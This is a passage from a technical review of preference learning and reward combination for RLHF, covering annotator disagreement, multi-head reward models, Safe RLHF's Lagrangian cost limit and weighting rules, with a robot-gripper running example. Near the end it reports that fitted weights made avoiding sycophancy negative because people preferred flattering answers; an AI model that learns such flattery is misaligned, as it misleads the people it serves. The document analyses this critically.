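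Distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of rewards, reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. However, its accuracy in predicting individual preferences fell to 53% and 57%, compared with 64% to 68% for most other models. Zhang and colleagues' version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly people preferred an answer, reached 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. The best result, 0.65 on HelpSteer2, came from a model that predicts the full spread of annotators' ratings. That model would still rank an agreed pair as more disputed than a truly disputed one about a third of the time, and its output doesn't show why people disagreed.

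Replacing people with a language model hides the disagreement as well. On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs people disagreed on and 73% of pairs they agreed on, compared with 43% of pairs that most people had called a tie. When a disputed pair had one answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A project that relied on this judge would get fairly consistent labels on questions that divide people.

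### Finding one hidden criterion per annotator

Some methods try to recover the missing criteria from patterns in the labels. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each annotator by a short list of hidden numbers, z, and make the reward depend on it. Training works as follows:

1. Pick an annotator and take several of that person's labels.
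2. An encoder network reads these labels and outputs a probability distribution over z.
3. Draw a z from the distribution and give it to the reward model, which scores both segments of a pair.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss.

For a label that prefers X to Y, the loss is

loss = −log P(X over Y | z) + KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with a reward that depends on z. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed starting distribution p, and discourages the encoder from overfitting to a few labels. If an engineer's first eight answers all favour the gentler clip, the encoder should give that engineer a z similar to those of other people who chose gentle clips. The policy also takes z as an input, so it can behave differently for different people.

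Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others. This makes it harder to train one policy for everyone, so Poddar and colleagues bound the rewards. They tested the method on three simulated robot environments and two language tasks with users whose preferences conflict. On the language tasks, they report that it predicted users' rewards 10–25% better than existing methods.

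The method requires labels grouped by annotator, but it doesn't need names for the criteria. It also can't distinguish a criterion from a consistent mistake. An operator who misread the question and always chose the worse attempt would get a z too, and the policy for that operator would learn to fail. TTP would correct this operator's labels, but it would also reverse the engineer's, because it assumes that everyone has the same objective.

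Another limitation is that z describes a person, whose criterion can change from one comparison to the next. If the engineer judges by wear when the gripper visibly strains and by task success the rest of the time, z has to describe a mixture of the two. The project would then have a reward for the engineer's overall judgment instead of a reward for wear.

### Finding criteria without annotators' identities

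Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to do without annotators' identities. Their method treats every label as a separate objective and searches for a varied set of reward functions or policies, each of which satisfies a different combination of labels. For reward functions, it goes as follows:

1. Create a pool of random candidates.
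2. Shuffle the labels. Keep only the candidates that agree with the first label, then only those that also agree with the second, and so on. If a label would eliminate every remaining candidate, skip it.
3. When one candidate remains or the labels run out, copy the result into a new pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles until the new pool is full. Make small random changes to its members and start again from step 2.

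Step 2 is called lexicase selection. If the engineer's label for Y over X comes early in the shuffle, the surviving candidates all rank Y above X, and an operator's later label for X over Y can't eliminate them. If the operator's label comes first, the survivors rank X above Y instead. Over many shuffles, selection can therefore keep candidates that suit either group, whereas a pooled model would fit one compromise.

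Keeping whole reward functions also preserves information that distributional preference learning loses. Suppose one group of annotators values three states A, B and C at 1, 1 and 0, and an equally large group values them at 0, 0 and 1. Every state is then worth 1 to half the people and 0 to the other half, so a model that learns a range for each state separately gives all three the same range. But a trajectory through A and B gives the first group 2 and the second group 0, while one through B and C gives each group 1. A designer who wants to treat both groups fairly needs to be able to tell these trajectories apart.

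Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the labels, meaning that no other policy satisfies all the same labels and more. The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors, and a wrong label becomes an objective like any other. If 5% of labels are wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten in a shuffle is a mistake, and these early labels have the most influence on which candidate survives. Isolated mistakes should matter less over many shuffles, since candidates that satisfy many different combinations of labels survive more often. But if many annotators made the same mistake, it would be indistinguishable from a criterion.

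The researchers tested the method on a synthetic problem, grid worlds, simulated robot-arm tasks where speed conflicts with safety, and language models. They report that it served distinct groups better than the alternatives, without any record of who belonged to which group. However, it produces a set of unnamed candidates. To find the one that suits a particular user, the researchers propose testing the candidates on a few examples from that user, so a project would still need some labels from a known source at the end.

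### PrefMoE

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use several reward heads, which are separate output networks on a shared base. A further network, the gate, looks at a segment and decides how much weight each head gets. The score of segment X is

R(X) = Σₖ gₖ(X) rₖ(X)

Here rₖ(X) is head k's score for the segment, and the gate's weights gₖ(X) add up to 1. The whole model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty for using some heads much more than others on average. Without the penalty, the gate soon relied on a single head.

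The researchers used about 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs, including some from Uni-RLHF. That project also asked crowd workers about named attributes of a simulated walker, but the labels used here were overall preferences. After training, the reward model scored a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, and a policy learned from the scored data. With only one head, the model is identical to the earlier method PrefMMT, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adding heads. The first two rows of the table give average scores on a standard benchmark scale, and the last gives success rates in per cent.

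| Tasks | Annotators | One head | Four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 100 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The extra heads clearly helped on the first two sets of tasks. The researchers attribute the gain to heads that specialise in different annotators' criteria, but the model's design makes this doubtful. The gate takes only the segment as input, not the annotator's identity, so the model makes the same prediction for an operator and an engineer who label the same pair. It is still a pooled reward model with a more flexible network, so it should rank segments by their Borda count, as other pooled models do.

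The gate can also weight the heads differently for the two segments in a pair, which an annotator with a single criterion would not do. Suppose the two heads score segment X at 3 and 1, and segment Y at 2 and 0.5. If the gate weights the heads 0.2 and 0.8 for X but 0.9 and 0.1 for Y, then X gets 1.4 and Y gets 1.85. The model would rank Y above X even though both heads score X higher.

Other results suggest that the heads partly protect against random error. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels at random, the average score on the walking, running and hopping tasks fell to 57.0 with one head but only to about 74 with four. The advantage of extra heads grew from 7 points to 17, even though random reversals do not follow any criterion.

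A test with different numbers of annotators fits the researchers' explanation better. With the total number of pairs held constant, extra heads made almost no difference when 10 people supplied the labels but a large difference when 100 did. More people may well bring more criteria, but they also vary more in how carefully they label, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

There is little direct evidence that the heads specialise. Yuan, Wang and colleagues say that on a hopping task one head appears to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress, but they don't measure this. They also say that a single head did better than four on the medium-sized maze, which they attribute to annotators having fewer strategies to disagree about. Their table, however, shows four heads scoring higher on that maze, 65.1 to 60.4.

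### Checking a recovered criterion

We can conclude that a head has learned wear only if it predicts labels specifically about wear, and does so better than the other heads. Better predictions overall or a better policy aren't enough. For example, a project could train four heads on overall preferences and then compare each head's predictions with 100 of the engineer's answers about wear. Even if all four heads were unrelated to wear, the best would agree with about 55% of the answers by chance, so the project should choose a head using one set of labels and test it on another.

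A high score could still be misleading when criteria are correlated. In the earlier example, the engineer agreed with the success reward on only 30% of pairs. A head that had learned success in reverse would predict 70% of the engineer's answers without containing any information about wear. Testing only on pairs with equal success would expose this, because such a head would do no better than chance there. Retraining with a different random starting point would also help. If the supposed wear head disappears, or combines with speed, it probably wasn't a stable feature of the labels.

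Uni-RLHF's walker data would suit this test because its clips already have separate labels for each attribute. The test would require collecting overall preferences for the same clips, training the heads on those preferences, and checking whether any head matches the labels for speed or torso height. If the heads can't recover something as visible as speed, they are unlikely to recover wear.

### Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

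Another way to get more information is to change the possible answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let an annotator give one of four:

- the first segment is better;
- the second segment is better;
- the two are equally good;
- the two are incomparable.

The last answer is for pairs like X and Y, where each attempt is better in a different way. Most systems make annotators choose between such attempts or discard the pair. The psychological studies that Drago and colleagues cite suggest that forcing a choice is a mistake. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

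Drago and colleagues note that "incomparable" can also mean that the annotator lacks information or finds the question unclear, but they model only conflicts between criteria. A labelling form should therefore offer "cannot tell" as a separate answer. Otherwise, an operator who can't see wear and an engineer who sees a real trade-off would tick the same box.

Their model extends Bradley–Terry to a reward vector. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first segment's advantages on two criteria. Each answer gets a score:

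- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: a
- incomparable: c|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + b

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The numbers a and b set how readily the annotator answers "equal" or "incomparable", and c sets how sensitive the annotator is to conflict. With more than two criteria, the last score uses the spread of the advantages around their average. With one criterion and only the first two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

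The table shows the model's predictions for a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5.

| Advantages of the first segment | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −1 | 27% | 4% | 27% | 41% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

An ordinary preference label can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, since people would split evenly in both.

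### Why the loss cannot be convex

The extra answers make training harder. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A convex loss has no separate dips where training can get stuck. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, but the loss for an "incomparable" label is not convex. In the table's example, that loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45, when the advantages are 3 and −3. It is the same when they are −3 and 3, because swapping the two segments doesn't make them comparable. Halfway between, at 0 and 0, the loss is 1.74, which is higher than a convex function with those two endpoints could be.

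Drago and colleagues prove that any sensible model has this problem when there are two or more criteria. They require "equal" to be the most likely answer when all advantages are zero, and "incomparable" to be the most likely when the criteria conflict strongly. Consider advantages of x and −x, and suppose the loss for every answer were convex as x varies:

1. At both extremes of x, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability is above one quarter and its loss stays finite. A convex function that levels off in both directions must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability, p, for every x.
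2. At x = 0, "equal" is more likely than "incomparable". The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p is below one half.
3. At the extremes, "equal" is less likely than p. A convex loss that levels off at one extreme can't be lower at x = 0 than at that extreme, so the probability of "equal" must fall all the way to zero there.
4. The two preference answers then share the remaining 1 − p at each extreme. Neither can reach p, and p is below one half, so both must stay above zero. By the argument in step 1, both are constant.
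5. If the other three probabilities are constant, so is the probability of "equal". But it is zero at the extremes and above one quarter at x = 0, which is a contradiction.

Training may therefore produce a reward vector that is not the best fit. The researchers give a procedure that finds the best fit for two criteria when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Finding an efficient procedure for three or more criteria is an open problem.

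Even after a perfect fit, someone has to work out which learned reward represents wear and which represents success. The formula depends only on the sum and spread of the advantages, so swapping the two criteria doesn't change its predictions. The labels always determine the sum, but with three or more criteria they can't separate the individual criteria, because infinitely many mixtures of them produce the same sum and spread.

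The researchers illustrated this on a small grid, using 5,000 comparisons from a scripted annotator that followed their formula. With two goals, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely resembled the true ones. When they added a third goal, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two learned rewards.

No people took part, and the model assumes one annotator who can judge every criterion. An operator who can't see wear, for example, will not call X and Y incomparable because of it. In a factory, an engineer's "incomparable" answer may be most useful as a trigger for the system to follow up with a separate question for each criterion.

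### Questions that separate the explanations

When an annotator keeps disagreeing with the shared reward, a project can often find the cause with a few extra questions. For example, the engineer agrees with the success reward on 30% of pairs. Carelessness alone can't explain this, because guessing would give about 50%. The engineer might be judging wear and be right 95% of the time, or might be judging success and be right 70% of the time, but with the answer keys reversed.

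If the project has force readings for some pairs, it can use them to separate these explanations without asking any questions. The table shows how often the engineer would choose the more successful attempt.

| Explanation | When that attempt is gentler | When that attempt is rougher | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges wear | 95% | 5% | 30% |
| Judges success with the keys reversed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

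If the project has no force readings, it can show the engineer 20 of the old pairs and ask separately about success and wear. If wear explains the old answers, the new answers about success should mostly agree with the reward, and the new answers about wear should match the old choices. An engineer with reversed keys would agree with the reward on about 30% of the success questions, and would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing on 14 or more of the 20. At the earlier prices, the test costs about $280. Some of the pairs should be ones where both criteria favour the same attempt, because the explanations differ most on those.

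Repeating the original question is most useful when the engineer agrees with the reward about half the time, which TTP would treat as guessing. A guesser gives the same answer again on only half the pairs, while an engineer who judges wear does so on most, even if wear is unrelated to success. An engineer with a consistent misunderstanding would also repeat most answers, so this test can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a different criterion.

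**Asking annotators for a short written reason** can expose a factual mistake. If the engineer writes that the robot dropped the part, anyone can check the video. If the engineer writes that the fingers slid under load, and the force log confirms it, the engineer has noticed something the operators missed. Zhang and colleagues had difficulty agreeing on causes, which is a good argument for asking the annotators themselves. Annotators may still give a reason that sounds better than their real one, so it helps to check whether the stated reason predicts their choices on other pairs.

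Comparing groups requires at least two engineers and two operators who label the same pairs. Suppose the operators are right about success 90% of the time. An engineer and an operator would agree on 34% of pairs whether the engineers judged wear or reversed the keys, so this figure alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Two engineers who both judge wear would agree on about 90% of pairs, while two who had both reversed the keys and made independent errors would agree on 58%. High agreement among engineers combined with low agreement with operators therefore suggests a different criterion. It could also come from a false belief that all the engineers share, which only a measurement of wear would reveal.

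Sometimes these questions show that nobody made a mistake. If the engineer and the operators agree that X was faster and Y was gentler but still choose differently overall, they disagree about how to weigh speed against gentleness, and more labels on either criterion won't resolve that disagreement.

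## Combining the separate rewards

A robot with one reward for task success and another for wear still needs a rule for choosing between a fast attempt and a gentle one. The simplest rule is to add the two rewards, but learned rewards have no common unit.

### The scale problem

Comparisons determine only the product of the rationality coefficient β and the reward, so annotators who answer more consistently produce larger learned rewards. Suppose attempt X is $1 better than attempt Y on task success, and Y is $1.50 better than X on wear. The operators judge success with a β of 2, and the engineer judges wear with a β of 0.5.

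| Criterion | Better attempt | True gap | β | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | X | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wear | Y | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the true rewards favour Y by 0.5, but the learned rewards favour X by 1.25. The engineer picks Y only 68% of the time, perhaps because the damage is hard to see, and this uncertainty makes wear count for less in the sum, as if it mattered less. Using separate reward models stops label counts from implicitly weighting the rewards, but β still weights them.

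When all annotators judge by one shared reward, Shejole and colleagues fix its scale by setting the root-mean-square of the rewards to 1. With several criteria, a common approach is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before weighting it, so that a reward with a large variance doesn't dominate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes GDPO, a training method for language models that does this.

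Normalization removes β, but the result then depends on how much the recorded attempts vary. The table shows three possibilities for the same X and Y.

| True spread, success and wear | Learned spread | Normalized gaps | Equal sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | Y |
| 1 and 1.5 | 2 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 | Tie |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 | X |

Normalization assumes that a typical difference in wear matters as much as a typical difference in success. In the last row, some recorded attempts damage the gripper badly, so the gap between X and Y looks small by comparison, even though it costs the same in dollars.

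The spread also changes during training. If the policy becomes gentler and the spread in wear falls to a tenth of its earlier value, dividing by the current spread makes the same difference in wear count ten times as much. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids such shifts by measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before reinforcement learning, and keeping them fixed. The weights then stay stable, but they reflect the behaviour of the initial fine-tuned model, not of the policy that training produces. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rescales each reward by its smallest and largest values among trajectories recorded under similar weights, so one extreme trajectory can set the whole range.

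*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) argues that normalizing each part separately erases the parts' relative sizes, so it divides all the parts by one common number instead. This makes sense when a designer chose those sizes on purpose, but with learned rewards it would preserve the distortion caused by β.

Ratings from annotators don't solve the problem either. As *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out, two people given the same 0 to 100 scale may use different parts of it, one scoring between 0 and 10 and the other between 90 and 100. A project needs information that relates the criteria to each other, such as repair bills for a few attempts, or comparisons in which someone weighs success against wear.

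### Scalarization rules

Suppose the scale problem is solved, and the robot can make three kinds of attempt, scored on task success and gentleness: a fast one at (1, 0), a gentle one at (0, 1) and a compromise at (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, but the compromise never has the highest weighted sum. With weights of w on success and 1 − w on gentleness, the compromise scores 0.45, while the fast attempt scores w and the gentle one 1 − w, at least one of which is always 0.5 or more.

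A robot that alternated between fast and gentle attempts would average (0.5, 0.5), which scores higher than the compromise on both criteria. Alternating may be acceptable if wear adds up over time, but not if one rough attempt can break the part.

The table compares the weighted sum with other rules, where a is success and b is gentleness.

| Rule | Score | Choice | Needs a common scale | Needs a zero point |
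|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wa + (1 − w)b | Fast or gentle | Yes | No |
| Limit on wear | a, if b is at least 0.4 | Compromise | No | For wear |
| Strict priority | a, with b breaking ties | Fast | No | No |
| Max-min | min(a, b) | Compromise | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | ⅔ of the lower + ⅓ of the higher | Compromise | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | √(ab) | Compromise | No | Yes |

Strict priority needs only the order of the attempts on each criterion. But learned rewards almost never tie exactly, so gentleness would hardly ever count. Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences in success below 0.07 count as ties, and three attempts have (success, gentleness) scores of (0.50, 0), (0.45, 0.1) and (0.40, 0.2). The second beats the first and the third beats the second, both on gentleness, but the first beats the third on success.

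Max-min uses only the lowest reward, so it ranks (0.45, 0.45) above (0.44, 1). Generalized Gini welfare instead sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives lower rewards more weight, so (0.44, 1) scores 0.63 and ranks first. Someone still has to choose how quickly the weights fall. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) also describes an extension that gives priority to certain people's rewards.

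The Nash rule takes the geometric mean of the rewards. Doubling one reward multiplies every attempt's score by the same factor, so the scale of each reward doesn't affect how attempts rank. But an attempt that scores zero on one criterion gets zero overall, however good it is on the other, and the rule doesn't work when rewards are negative.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward, but max-min, Gini and Nash depend on it. Adding 1 to every gentleness score changes no predicted label, but it turns the three outcomes into (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0.45, 1.45), and the fast attempt then ranks first under all three rules.

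Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a formula that covers several of these rules:

score = (Σᵢ αᵢrᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The weights αᵢ add up to 1. The combined reward is a weighted sum at p = 1, approaches a weighted Nash rule as p approaches 0, and approaches max-min as p falls towards minus infinity. With equal weights, the compromise is chosen once p is below about 0.87, so lowering p slightly from 1 can change the choice.

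Rules other than the weighted sum are also harder to train with. Vamplew and colleagues stress that a non-linear rule has to apply to the totals an agent accumulates, not to the rewards from each step. If an agent earns (1, 0) in one step and (0, 1) in the next, its total is (1, 1), which has a max-min score of 1. Applying max-min to each step would give 0 both times.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compared seven rules for combining rewards on chatbots. A language model judged pairs of answers on 12 principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and Williams trained a separate reward model for each principle. Every rule produced a better chatbot than a single reward model did, but the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise. Labels for some principles were fairly strongly correlated, which would make the rules agree. The choice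 of rule should matter more for criteria that conflict, like speed and wear.

Some of the seven rules can give odd results. The median of 12 scores stays the same however far the five lowest fall. Williams's soft version of max-min averages the rewards with weights proportional to e^(−R/T), where T is a temperature, so lower rewards get more weight. With T = 1 and one reward at 0, raising the other from 1 to 3 lowers the score from 0.27 to 0.14, because the improved reward loses so much weight. This violates Williams's requirement that raising a reward never lower the score.

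### Safe RLHF

Setting a limit on one criterion avoids having to say exactly how much it is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a chatbot based on the language model Alpaca-7B, training it to be as helpful as possible while limiting harm.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same question separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when asked for one overall preference.

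The researchers trained an ordinary reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the harm labels. For two answers y and z, where y is the more harmful, the cost model's loss is

loss = −log σ(C(y) − C(z)) − log σ(s_y C(y)) − log σ(s_z C(z))

Here s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two treat each safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer with zero cost.

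A limit would be meaningless without those two terms. Comparisons can show that one answer is more harmful than another, but not whether either is safe. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 1.2. Subtracting 2 from every cost leaves the first term unchanged but gives this answer a cost of −0.8, which is on the safe side of zero. The loss for its unsafe label then rises from 0.26 to 1.17, so training moves the costs back up.

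For the gripper, the engineer could compare attempts and also mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable for daily use. If β affects the comparisons and the marks in the same way, the zero point is where the engineer is equally likely to mark an attempt acceptable or unacceptable, whatever their β. A limit at zero therefore also avoids the scale problem. Different engineers may still have different standards for what is acceptable.

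### How the limit becomes a changing weight

Dai and colleagues train the chatbot to maximise the average reward while keeping J = (average cost) + d at or below zero, where d is a safety margin that they choose. They use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

1. Generate answers with the current chatbot and score them with both models.
2. Update the chatbot to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ).
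3. Raise λ if J is above zero, and lower it if J is below zero.
4. Repeat with new answers.

The division in step 2, which *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) writes out, keeps the training signal from growing with λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 3, cost gets 75% of the weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives the update in step 3 as

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ

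where α is a learning rate. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, the new λ is 1.05. With J = −0.5, it is 0.95.

After three rounds of collecting labels and training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test questions fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the chatbot gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would judge it more helpful than the original about 89% of the time and more harmless about 80%. Not all of this improvement came from the limit, because from the second round the researchers also added questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

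Dai and colleagues tested the limit more directly by comparing Safe RLHF with chatbots trained on R − νC, using seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one criterion but worsened the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 was the judge. In theory, a fixed weight could do as well, because once λ settles, Safe RLHF is optimising a weighted sum with that λ. Its main advantage is therefore that it finds a suitable weight during training.

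Because each update uses a weighted sum, the method also can't settle on the compromise attempt. Suppose gentleness has to average at least 0.4. The robot could make the fast attempt 60% of the time and the gentle one 40%, for an average of (0.6, 0.4). This meets the limit, although most attempts are as rough as possible. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on each answer, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. With a limit on the average, a very safe answer can offset a harmful one.

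Later methods for language models address some of these problems. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF (2025), which requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Constraining the distribution would suit a gripper that one hard squeeze can break. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing λ with a fixed penalty.

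Dai and colleagues tested only one-turn conversations, but a robot's wear builds up over many actions. The cost for a robot therefore has to measure total wear over an attempt, which can be too high even when every step stays under a limit.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

If nobody can state the weights, a system can infer them from overall comparisons. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, first learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. They then ask one person which of two complete attempts is better overall, and assume

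P(X over Y) = σ(w · [r(X) − r(Y)])

where r is the vector of learned rewards and w the unknown weights. The method keeps a probability distribution over w. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to make weights that predicted the answer more likely, then trains the policy with the average weights. It picks pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

This can also correct the scale problem. In the earlier example, the learned rewards favored X by 2 on success and Y by 0.75 on wear. If a manager who knows what delays and repairs cost prefers Y overall, wear probably needs at least 2/0.75, or about 2.7, times the weight of success. Fully correcting for the difference in β would take a ratio of 4, and more comparisons could bring the estimate closer to that. Peschl and colleagues still normalize each reward by dividing it by the return of a policy that imitates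 the expert. Otherwise, when rewards are large, a single answer could rule out too many weights.

In the simplest test of MORAL, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people from a small grid and spend time at a fire extinguisher. A scripted annotator compared pairs of attempts, preferring the one that saved more people or, if they tied, the one that spent more time at the extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, MORAL saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent with one reward model, trained on 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps there. MORAL also had the advantage of 50 demonstrations and a hand-written reward for the extinguisher.

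A weighted sum could imitate strict priority here because the number of people saved is always a whole number. If saving one more person is worth more than 75 steps at the extinguisher, saving more people always gives a higher total.

In a larger test, the agent had to divide its time between delivering packages, helping people and cleaning. Its behaviour mostly matched the scripted annotator's target balance, but errors rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random. No people took part in either test.

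Overall comparisons can only reweight existing rewards. When the scripted annotator preferred attempts that broke more vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because both learned rewards penalised breaking them. This limit offers some protection against a malicious annotator, but it also means that if no reward in the vector measures wear, more overall comparisons cannot add one that does.

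Xiong and Singh estimate the weights differently, from how often people name each criterion. For each pair, a person names the criterion with the greatest difference and says which option is better on it. The model assumes

P(naming criterion i) ∝ exp(αᵢ × |gap on criterion i|)

With equal weights and the learned gaps of 2 and 0.75, people would name success 65% of the time. The method would work poorly for wear if most annotators were operators. They would seldom mention wear because they can't see it, so its estimated weight would be too low, as if they didn't care about it.

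### Keeping several policies

A project can also postpone the choice of weights by training a set of policies and choosing among them later. Adikari and colleagues intend each person to pick whichever of LEMUR's six policies suits them. Vamplew and colleagues recommend such sets when preferences may change, because switching policies needs no retraining. They warn that most methods for producing these sets are efficient with only a few objectives, typically two to four.

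Adikari and colleagues checked whether LEMUR's set contains a single policy that serves both annotators. They calculated the Generalized Gini welfare of individual runs on Cheetah, giving the worse-off annotator a weight of two thirds. LEMUR's best run scored 4,886 on average, compared with 3,313 for Pb-MORL. The standard deviations over five training runs were 412 and 929, so the difference is about 3.5 standard errors.

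Higher Gini welfare doesn't necessarily mean a fairer result. Of the two Cheetah policies compared earlier, the faster has a Gini welfare of 1,767 and the slower 605, even though the annotators' returns differ by 847 under the faster policy and only 322 under the slower. LEMUR's lead could therefore come mainly from running faster. Adikari and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic and leave open which trade-off is fair. Training LEMUR directly on Gini welfare worked about as well on Cheetah as training on weighted sums, which is unsurprising when both annotators benefit from speed.

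The researchers also tried to create a compromise without further training. They trained one policy for each annotator from the same starting parameters, then averaged the two policies' parameters in different proportions.

| Share of B's policy | Return for A | Return for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

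The even blend was the worst for both annotators. Two networks can produce good behaviour through different internal calculations, and averaging their parameters may give a network that performs neither calculation. Vamplew and colleagues describe earlier work that blended language models this way, but those models were fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model. Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only when the networks stay in a connected region of good solutions.

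*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also argues for combining policies instead of rewards, partly because weighted sums are sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Language models can also be combined by multiplying the probabilities they assign to an answer, each raised to the power of that model's weight. Xiong and Singh explain that this gives exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards if each model was trained with the same penalty for moving away from a common starting model. The result is therefore just as sensitive to scale. The equivalence also wouldn't hold exactly for a robot, because its actions change the choices it faces later.

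### Reaching a target for several groups

Xiong and Singh's own method handles non-linear rules by solving a series of weighted sums. It starts from a target set, which contains all the outcomes that are good enough under the chosen rule. For max-min with a threshold of 0.45, these are the outcomes with at least 0.45 on both criteria. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
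2. Average its outcome with those of the previous policies.
3. Find the point in the target set closest to this average.
4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the new weights, and repeat.

Suppose the first policy makes the fast attempt, (1, 0). The closest target point is (1, 0.45), so the next round puts all the weight on gentleness and produces (0, 1). The average of the two is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the target set. But this result mixes two extremes, so it meets the target only on average, as Safe RLHF does.

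Each group can have its own target set, and the method aims for outcomes that are in every set. If production wants success of at least 0.6 and maintenance wants gentleness of at least 0.6, no mixture of the three attempts satisfies both. The method would approach (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.1 short of each group's target.

The researchers tested a practical version on a language model with separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With p = 0.5, it came closer to the target than three alternatives for all five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. For harmlessness and humour, it did better than the method that multiplies probabilities in two of five cases and nearly tied with it in the other three.

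The max-min results were mixed, although the researchers describe them as better. On harmlessness and humour, the lower of the two scores was 1.10, compared with 1.15 for an existing max-min method. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 0.03, compared with −0.14. These scores came from reward models, so they also depend on those models' scales and zero points.

### Who should set the weights

None of these rules settles who should choose the weights, the limit or the target. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods alone can't determine which values an agent should have.

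Designers usually choose the weights, and they can correct flaws in the data. When Williams fitted weights to a dataset of human preferences, avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight because people had tended to prefer the more flattering answers. A designer could set that weight to zero or make it positive. The chatbot would then match the dataset slightly less well, but might better do what the designer wants. A designer could also overrule preferences that people have good reasons for.

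Letting users choose works best when they bear the consequences. If an operator picks the fast policy, the maintenance department may have to pay for the repairs. Experts know more about their own criterion, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much it matters. An engineer can determine the force at which the gripper's fingers crack, which is a good basis for a limit. But weighing a shorter gripper life against a late order also requires knowing what the delay would cost.

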